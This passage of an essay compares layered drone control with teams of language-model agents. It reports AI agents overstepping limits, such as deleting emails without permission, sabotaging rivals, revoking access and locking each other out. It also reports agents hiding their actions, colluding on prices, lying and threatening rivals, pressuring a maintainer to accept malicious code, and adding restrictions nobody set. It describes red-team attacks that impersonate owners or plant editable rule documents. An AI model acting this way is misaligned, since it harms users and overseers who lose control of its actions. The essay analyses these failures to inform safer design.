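|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Large language model (122 billion parameters) on the platform | 5 s | 2.55 s | Whether to move drones' connections away from crowded stations |
| Tactical | Smaller language model (9 billion parameters) on each drone | 1 s | 0.6 s | How much weight to give to progress, connection quality and safety |
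| Operational | Small trained neural network on each drone | 0.05 s | Within each step | Rotor speeds and which station to use |

The middle layer's name is not quite accurate, because the layer adjusts one drone's priorities and does not divide work within a group. It outputs three weights, which it might set to 0.2 for progress, 0.1 for the connection and 0.7 for safety when another drone comes too close. The fast controller takes 20 steps between updates and keeps using the last valid weights if a new set is late, so a slow language model can't stop the drone from steering.

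The delay still matters for the strategic layer. A drone flying at 12 metres per second travels about 31 metres while the large model makes a decision. By the time the next decision replaces that one, the information behind the old decision is 7.55 seconds old and the drone has moved about 91 metres. This delay is acceptable for balancing the load on base stations but far too long for avoiding a drone 5 metres away.

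Yan and colleagues simulated between 5 and 30 drones in an airspace one kilometre square and 300 metres high. They compared their layered design with the same kind of fast controller alone and with another learning method. The layered design overtook the fast controller after about 1,500 training episodes and reached the highest final reward. Its drones survived for nearly the maximum length of an episode and had the lowest probability of switching between stations. The results are presented as curves, without a table of collision rates, and the system was not tested on real drones.

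The comparison supports adding language models above a fast controller, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the timing, because the researchers did not vary the intervals or remove one language model at a time. The fast layer is a learned network with no proven bound on its error. In the published algorithm, this network continues to learn during flight, and the weights change the rewards it learns from. If it responds to new weights only through that learning, 20 steps may be too few for its behaviour to settle before the next update.

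## Where the analogy fails: instructions in natural language

In Yan and colleagues' simulation, the language model on each drone sends the fast controller three weights, and a formula determines what each weight does. A lead agent instead sends its workers sentences, which another language model has to interpret. Prose therefore doesn't meet the third condition for designing layers separately, which is that the interface has a fixed meaning.

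### Fields and what goes in them

The underwater vehicles described earlier shared a file that defined every field of a command, so a depth of 40 metres had only one meaning. Delegating in natural language is more flexible, but *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that it relies on the lead agent's wording instead of "a typed contract", a definition that software can check.

Developers can divide an assignment into fields, but the contents are still prose. Teaching slides from UT Austin show a sample assignment with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. Under one boundary, the worker must stop after "one falsifiable cause or 12 minutes". Software can enforce the 12 minutes, but the lead and worker may interpret "falsifiable cause" differently.

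A field can also hold a valid value with the wrong meaning. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to check a website's visitor numbers and, if they were high enough, create a task due "next Friday". The current date in the test was Thursday 30 November 2023, and the expected answer was 8 December. One agent read the data and passed only the required fields to a second agent, which created the task. With one language model, the first agent entered 1 December. The second agent couldn't detect the error, because 1 December is a valid date and it hadn't received the original phrase. With another model, the first agent worked out the right date, but tried to use a tool it had no permission for and reported that there was nothing to do. A single agent succeeded with both models because the phrase, the current date and the final step were in one context.

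### The receiver's attention

A drone's radio limits what it can send, whereas agents in a data centre can send one another almost anything but are limited by how much the receiver can read. The 1,000 agents that Martin describes wrote about 2 billion tokens, and a context window of a million tokens would hold 0.05 per cent of that. Anthropic notes that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it, so long briefings add a lot of work.

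A message can also arrive without having any effect. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gave each of several simulated users an agent and had the agents place a group food order. Blocking the agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task did. The link had already delivered the messages, so a faster link wouldn't have helped.

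Someone therefore has to select what the receiver reads, and the sender may not know what matters. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives the example of a service centre with 12 appointments and staff for 11. One outside provider would cover the gap. A specialist agent can report whether one particular provider is free, or whether any provider is free. Both reports are accurate and fit into a single yes or no, but which one is better depends on what the lead can do next. A yes about the particular provider completes the plan at once, whereas after a yes about any provider, the lead still has to open the record to find the provider's name.

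An agent that summarises its work for later use usually has to choose what to keep before it knows what question the summary will need to answer. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) includes this limit in its model. A worker starting a new task knows what it has to do but can't see the lead's conversation. In the system described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the lead can attach background notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false. This list saves the worker from trying to prove them, but only if the lead realises it is relevant.

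### What survives successive handovers

Strong models can copy a message accurately many times. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had chains of agents pass on a brief containing 12 facts. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to restate all of it. After six handovers, a strong model had preserved at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in each of five formats, from free prose to fixed fields. A much smaller model preserved between 61 and 82 per cent. Fixed fields slowed the smaller model's losses after the first message but didn't correct errors. When Zeng replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway along the chain, the wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the format.

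Zeng also cites an earlier version of Ao and colleagues' study, in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages. Zeng attributes the difference to the task, because agents in that study had to transform the information as well as copy it.

Handing over unfinished work is harder still. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or eight agents played one round each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The limit was long enough for the designers to state all the rules of each game. For all six models, the chain learned less than the single agent. Between 19 and 48 per cent of what the single agent gained from experience was lost in the chain, which after eight rounds had typically learned as much as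 the single agent had after about four.

Liu separated the causes by changing one thing at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chains lost the most.

| What each player knows about earlier rounds | What the writer of the note can read | Average score in rounds 5 to 8 (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
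| A 300-character note | The full record of all rounds so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Everything, because one agent plays all the rounds | No note | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss. Fitting the record into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by a further 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total loss. This share was 82 per cent for a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and 40 per cent for a weaker one.

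The notes kept conclusions well but were slow to add new ones. Across all the games, a rule that GPT-6.1 Sol stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 89 per cent of the time, while a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. The share of correct rules stops growing when losses equal gains. If *p* is that share, and we ignore wrongly stated rules, this happens when

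0.11*p* = 0.14(1 − *p*)

so *p* is 56 per cent. In the experiment, the share rose from 30 per cent after the first round to 50 per cent by the fifth and stayed there. Liu's explanation is that some rules become apparent only when an agent compares several rounds. An agent that has seen one round doesn't know which observations a successor will need, so it leaves them out. Asking the writers to revise the old note or to list what was confirmed and what was still open made little difference.

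### Limits disappear before goals do

Long-running agents make similar handovers to themselves. When the context is nearly full, the harness has the agent write a summary and deletes the history, and the agent continues from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The average per summary ranged from 0.51 omitted rules for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so part of the rise may be due to models that omit more rules writing more of the later summaries.

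The same researchers examined 269 instructions from real programming sessions. Summaries omitted 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a forgotten feature from its own files, but the files may not record an instruction to leave something alone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent disobeyed an instruction after its context was summarised. They asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the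 summary kept the instruction (8 per cent).

Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such instructions on average. A separate program that extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary raised that share to more than 90 per cent.

### Techniques from sparse links

| Technique | Why drones use it | Value for agents in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by exception | It saves radio capacity | It saves the lead's context, if the worker or its harness can recognise the exception |
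| Short messages with fixed fields | They fit a slow link | They suit quantities, file names and permissions, but goals still need words |
| Sending a summary instead of the record | The record is too large to send | Discarding the record no longer has a point, since the team can store it |
| Keeping only the newest report | Old reports hold up new ones | It loses its point, and a pattern may appear only across several reports |
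| Ranking messages before sending | The sender has few chances to transmit | The ranking moves to the receiver, which has to choose what to read first |

Reporting by exception is the agents' version of event-triggered communication. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a worker runs on its own and returns control to the lead when it needs an adjustment. The lead can then revise the task and let the same worker continue with its context intact. But agents often fail to report gaps in their work, so software should detect as many exceptions as possible, such as a failed test or an exhausted budget.

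Storing the record is not enough. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that the agent could open later. This didn't improve results for any model, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers from 0.38 to about 0.24. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent unaware of what was removed has little reason to look for it, which may explain this. In Liu's experiment, by contrast, the writer of each note had the record in front of it. A team should therefore give the record to whoever writes the next summary, rather than rely on a later reader to open it.

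### Facts split among four agents

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether agents bring up information that only they have. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option. Each agent also held facts of its own, which together showed that the other option was better. Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions for each model.

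Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

A few messages could have carried every fact, so the link was not the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found the same tendency in groups of agents running GPT-4.1, which mostly discussed what every member already knew. Human groups do this too, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026).

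A fixed procedure might help by requiring every agent to post all its facts before any agent states a preference. Each would then have the same evidence as the single agent. This is practical with a dozen facts but not with a million lines of code, where each agent again has to judge which of its facts matter. The agents also have to believe what the others post.

### Four scouts, one of them lying

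Another of Anthropic's experiments tested what happens when a report is false. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts, all scripts rather than language models, each reported part of the truth, but one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

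Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85 per cent as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. The researchers also calculated the results of two simple rules. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it, much as a flight controller with three similar sensors can discard the one that disagrees. Software can apply such a rule to numbers in the same units, but if the reports are paragraphs, a language model first has to decide whether they contradict each other.

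The problems in the two experiments need opposite corrections. An agent that trusts others more will accept a decisive fact from a lone colleague, but it will also believe the liar. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust solves both problems. People use institutions such as courts and peer review, which make trust depend on the source and the evidence. Agents in a team could cite the file or test result behind a report, so that the receiver can check a surprising claim.

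### Orders and data in the same form

A drone's flight controller accepts commands only as messages of certain types. If the camera films a sign with the word "LAND" on it, the picture is still only data. An AI agent, however, receives its orders, the files it reads and other agents' messages as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, whereas a database can keep them strictly apart. Any text an agent reads while working can therefore act as a command, whether or not someone planted it deliberately.

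Telephone networks once had a similar weakness, because control signals travelled on the same channel as voices and callers could imitate them by whistling. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel (Schneier on Security, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, 2024). Nobody has found an equally complete fix for language models. Developers can reduce the problem by marking some text as data and training models to give it less weight.

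The confusion can arise without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, had two small open-weight models do office and programming tasks and then write a summary for a successor. A ledger recorded which actions each task allowed. In one set of tests, 0.1 per cent of one model's summaries and 1.3 per cent of the other's contained a permission that the ledger did not support. Chu traced 42 such summaries from several sets. Half followed a casual remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron runs scheduled jobs). Another 18 followed an approval that someone had since withdrawn.

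Some successors acted on these permissions. When Chu replaced the false permission with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chu chose it after seeing the data.

The summaries also contained invented restrictions, in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of cases for the two models. When Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the original instructions with one that specified where such requirements come from, invented restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent. Precise wording can restore part of what a fixed interface provides, but the harness still has to limit the agent's authority. David C passes on the rule that an agent should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing.

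### Conveying the purpose

Natural language lets a superior explain why the work matters, which no fixed message format can match. An agent that knows the purpose is to keep a person in view can work out that it should follow a bicycle, even if the ten-drone team's stored rules would not cover that case.

Tomašev and colleagues list "clarity of intent" among the elements of delegation. *Use and Disuse* (2026) instructs an agent to record each purpose with a reason and a condition for completion. If an attempt fails, the agent keeps the purpose and looks for another way to achieve it. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the agent in charge of a subtask receives the original request and the descriptions of the tasks above its own, which keeps the purpose from being paraphrased at each level.

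However, the receiving agent has to infer the purpose of an instruction from its words. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), which examines military uses, argues that such an agent reinterprets the commander's intent instead of pursuing it directly, and that its memory of earlier tasks can change its priorities.

User complaints suggest that agents depart from instructions more often than they follow them too rigidly. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 13.0 per cent of users' reports of failed delegation involved an agent violating an explicit instruction, and 0.5 per cent involved a failure to adapt when circumstances changed. These figures cover only complaints, and users may notice a broken instruction more easily than a missed chance to adapt.

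A lead can therefore explain the purpose in prose, as long as the limits don't depend on how the worker interprets the explanation. In the bank's migration, a worker told that the owners want to switch off the old database may sensibly ask whether anyone still needs an obscure report before spending an hour on its query. But it could also conclude that deleting the old records early would help. The harness should block that deletion whatever the worker's reasoning.

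## Where the analogy fails: identical agents and conflicting goals

Sending three drones to do one drone's job adds safety only if the same fault is unlikely to stop all three. The drone design depends on this, and on each lower layer doing only what the layer above specifies. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for example, divides swarm control into three layers, each of which tracks the reference generated by the layer above, so the layers don't pursue conflicting goals. Language-model agents may not meet either condition, because they can all make the same mistake at once and can work against one another.

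### Three drones, one cause

In the ten-drone flight, one of three waiting drones received the take-off message. Suppose that each drone has a one-in-three chance of receiving such a message. If the three chances are independent, the probability that at least one drone takes off is

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27

or about 70 per cent. If the drones always receive the message together or miss it together, the probability is 33 per cent, no better than with a single drone.

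Many real cases lie in between. Suppose interference blocks the whole group's radio half the time, and each drone receives two messages in three the rest of the time. Each drone still receives one message in three overall, but extra drones help much less.

| How the failures are related | At least one of 3 drones takes off | At least one of 10 drones takes off |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 98% |
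| Interference blocks everyone half the time | 48% | 50% |
| All receive the message or all miss it | 33% | 33% |

Engineers call this common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) defines it as the failure of two or more components, within a critical period, because of a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. The coupling mechanism is whatever exposes all the components to that cause, such as a common design, maintenance routine or environment.

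Software is a strong coupling mechanism, because every copy contains the same faults. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts a standard calculation to software in control systems. The standard version assumes that a fraction *β* of each component's failures affects all components at once. Suppose three components each fail 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If *β* is 10 per cent, they fail together about one time in a thousand, and adding a fourth component would hardly change that.

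The assumption of separate failure doesn't fully hold for drones either. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes swarms in which every drone runs the swarm's control algorithm and relies on sensors such as GPS. A fault in the algorithm or a jammed signal could therefore affect them all. Weather can too. Australia's transport safety investigator (ATSB, 2025) examined a drone show that lost 427 of its 500 aircraft in a harbour. The wind had reached more than twice the published limit. The ground computer displayed the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know it was displayed, and the software gave no warning. If each drone had independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the show would have lost about five.

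### Thirty agents with the same idea

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its context and the program around it. Anthropic found that when these are the same or similar, agents often make the same choice even if they have countless options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of changes to the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

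In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned one another about.

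A duplicate name is easy to change, but the same tendency can waste a lot of work. Suppose 30 agents each pick one of 100 bugs to fix. They cover about 26 different bugs if they all pick at random, but only about 12 if 18 of them pick the same bug and the rest pick at random. In the Fermat teams, agents could see which tasks others had claimed, which avoids most duplication even when agents have the same preferences.

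Identical choices cause more harm when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Frequent requests may help an agent if the others ask less often, but here they mostly flooded the system.

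Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules, but notes that whether this works would depend on the agents' instructions and how readily the model cooperates. Even when agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the others, but all do better if everyone cooperates. For the job queue, a limit on requests would be more dependable than an agreement because the system could enforce it on every agent.

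### How much does a second model add?

A team can reduce shared errors by giving its members different models. Hammond, Chan and colleagues suggest this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) because a few similar models may come to run a great many agents. They also suggest introducing model updates gradually. In the bank's migration, one worker could try a new model before the other nineteen switch to it.

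Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

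This reduces the value of a second opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such error. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so these accuracy figures would not apply to easier tasks, but the panel was worth about two votes in the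 other tests too.

A majority vote can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. At least one of the 15 gave the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that no method of choosing among the models' answers can be right more often than 1 − *β*, where *β* is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This is not the *β* in the reliability calculation. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so the ceiling was 94.8 per cent. In a separate test with 15 models, programs that tried to predict which model would answer a question best captured essentially none of the possible gain. Mixing models can still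 help, since a diverse group did better than one with more correlated errors when the models were of similar quality.

An external check makes a mixed team much more valuable. Lean accepts a correct proof no matter which model wrote it, so only one prover on a team has to succeed, and the team can get close to Chen's ceiling.

Agents can also differ in what they know. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to behave less alike than those in its tests, because they will have different backgrounds. A reviewer that receives only the original request and the finished code may find an error that the worker's explanation would have hidden. But separate contexts don't help if both agents rely on the same faulty source.

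*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Over two weeks, twenty researchers looked for weaknesses in agents that had their own email, chat accounts and computers. One researcher emailed two agents, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email, but they confirmed their decision by asking on the chat account that the researcher had said was compromised, and each took the other's agreement as support. If the warning had been true, both would have been wrong for the same reason.

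### Three incompatible orders

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can also come into conflict even if each one faithfully serves its user, because those users may want incompatible things.

Anthropic tested this with three copies of the same model. All three had to port a Python program on a shared server, each to a different language. None knew about the others at first. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

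Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage their work. The agents interfered with one another's programs, revoked one another's access and disguised some of their own actions. Anthropic distinguished four outcomes:

- force, when one agent locked the others out
- passivity, when all but one gave up
- truce, when all of them agreed on a way to end the conflict
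- no settlement within the four hours.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of their episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The 98 per cent figure is based on how episodes ended, so it includes some in which one agent first won by force and later restored the others' access.

In many truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflicting instructions and asked for a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to find out which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

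The contest was better than sabotage, but it left the agents to decide whose instructions to drop. In a layered team, that decision belongs to the strategic layer. The agents could have stopped and reported the contradiction as soon as they found it, as the worker in the bank's migration does when it finds a query with no equivalent in the new database.

A drone that receives two contradictory position commands may fly back and forth between the positions or follow the newer command. It will fail at one task or both, but it cannot stop the other command at its source. The layer above would also detect a problem from the resulting tracking error.

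The three agents had no common lead, so the experiment does not directly test a layered team. A lead that received all three requests might have noticed the contradiction before assigning any work. The result is most relevant to a company where several departments send their own agents to the same server. A simple precaution would be to let only one agent at a time change the program and have a person decide which agent gets permission.

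### Raising prices without a private channel

Sometimes agents cooperate when their owner wants them to compete. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents as sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

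Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other, as long as each sees the others' prices and expects them to respond to a cut. Suppose three sellers pay $10 for an item and all charge $15, so each earns a third of the $5 profit per round, or $1.67. A seller that cuts its price to $14 takes the whole sale and earns $4 that round. If the others respond with a price war that reduces later profits to zero, the seller earns only that $4 over ten rounds, compared with $16.70 if everyone had stayed at $15.

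Copies of one model might choose the same price independently, as they chose the same branch name, so matching prices don't prove that the agents agreed on them. Customers pay too much in either case, so a market operator should monitor prices as well as messages.

Collusion was less common in a similar game in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Three sellers could message one another over ten rounds, and the researchers counted rising or persistently high prices as collusion. It occurred in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also favoured long-term profit, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient personality. Five runs per condition are too few to show which instructions matter, but they show that collusion is not inevitable.

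Huang and colleagues also had three agents share a computer with 20 cheap hours available for jobs that needed 30 hours in total. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent used this power, always to help the third. When the favour was free, the first and third agents tended to take all the cheap hours, and the second couldn't finish. An $80 fee for each favour made this less common. Across their experiments, the researchers found that warnings in the instructions often failed when agents still gained by ignoring them. Changing the rules of the queue was more effective in this experiment.

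A layered team can have the same problem if it relies on one agent to find another's mistakes. A reviewer that approves a worker's code in return for easy approval of its own would defeat the purpose of the review. Hammond and colleagues list collusion among the risks to safety methods that set AI systems against one another.

### Closed and open sets of actions

The agents' permitted actions limit the harm that a conflict or a shared error can do. The operational layer described by Martinez-Lorenzo and colleagues has only seven states, so even if a drone could be in any combination of them, an engineer would have only 128 combinations to examine. A drone in the wrong state may crash or follow the wrong person, but no state lets it rewrite the team's mission or change another drone's permissions.

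An agent with a shell can run any command its account allows. There are more than 10³⁹ possible strings of 20 typed characters. Most are meaningless, but the rest are still too many to test. In the migration experiment, the agents had administrator rights on the shared server, so they could lock out a colleague with an ordinary command.

The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. One researcher persuaded an agent that belonged to someone else to adopt a set of rules stored in an outside document, which the researcher could still edit. The agent later removed people from a chat server because the document listed them as banned. It also shared the document with a second agent without being asked, so ordinary information sharing gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

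An open set of actions can cause trouble even without an attacker. When a researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another case, an agent had promised to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it, so it wiped its own email program with the researcher's approval. The agent's owner could no longer use the program, and the email was still on the provider's server.

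Some agents respected limits that the software did not enforce. One refused to edit email records directly, although it had access to the storage that held them. Another warned a fellow agent that a researcher was making suspicious requests to both of them, and the fellow agent agreed to be more careful. Shapira and colleagues set out to show which failures were possible, not how common they were. They did not follow the software's security recommendations, and a better-protected system would have prevented some of the failures.

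The open set of actions also makes agents useful, since nobody can list in advance every command a software project will need. Developers can leave most actions open and use limits below the model to block the few that change goals, permissions or other agents' accounts. In the migration experiment, accounts without administrator rights would have made lockouts much harder. But the agents could still have overwritten one another's work, so someone would have had to resolve the conflicting orders.

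### Will better models solve the problem?

Newer models settled the migration conflict much more often, and usually faster. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens unresolved. Anthropic says the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. If later models keep improving at this, some of the precautions above may become unnecessary.

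But greater capability doesn't guarantee that. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before settling the conflict productively, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force more quickly. Good behaviour in one setting may also not carry over to another. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, the model with the 98 per cent truce rate, pressured the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

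Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that better models may also have a larger share of their remaining errors in common. Suppose two models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and both wrong 2 per cent of the time. The second model is then right in four-fifths of the cases where the first is wrong. If their successors are each wrong 3 per cent of the time and both wrong 2 per cent of the time, the second successor is right in only a third of the cases where the first is wrong, so a second opinion adds less even though both models are much more accurate.

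Training agents for teamwork is also difficult because agents that defer too readily may join in a colleague's misconduct, while agents that hold too firmly to their own task may fight over a shared server. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed to their deference to one another in the attack on Hugging Face. Some of those agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, although OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weaker refusals. Anthropic had the opposite problem when it trained Claude to resist hostile agents. In a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses, Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals. This behaviour disappeared after Anthropic removed that training and some business-specific training when preparing Opus 4.8.
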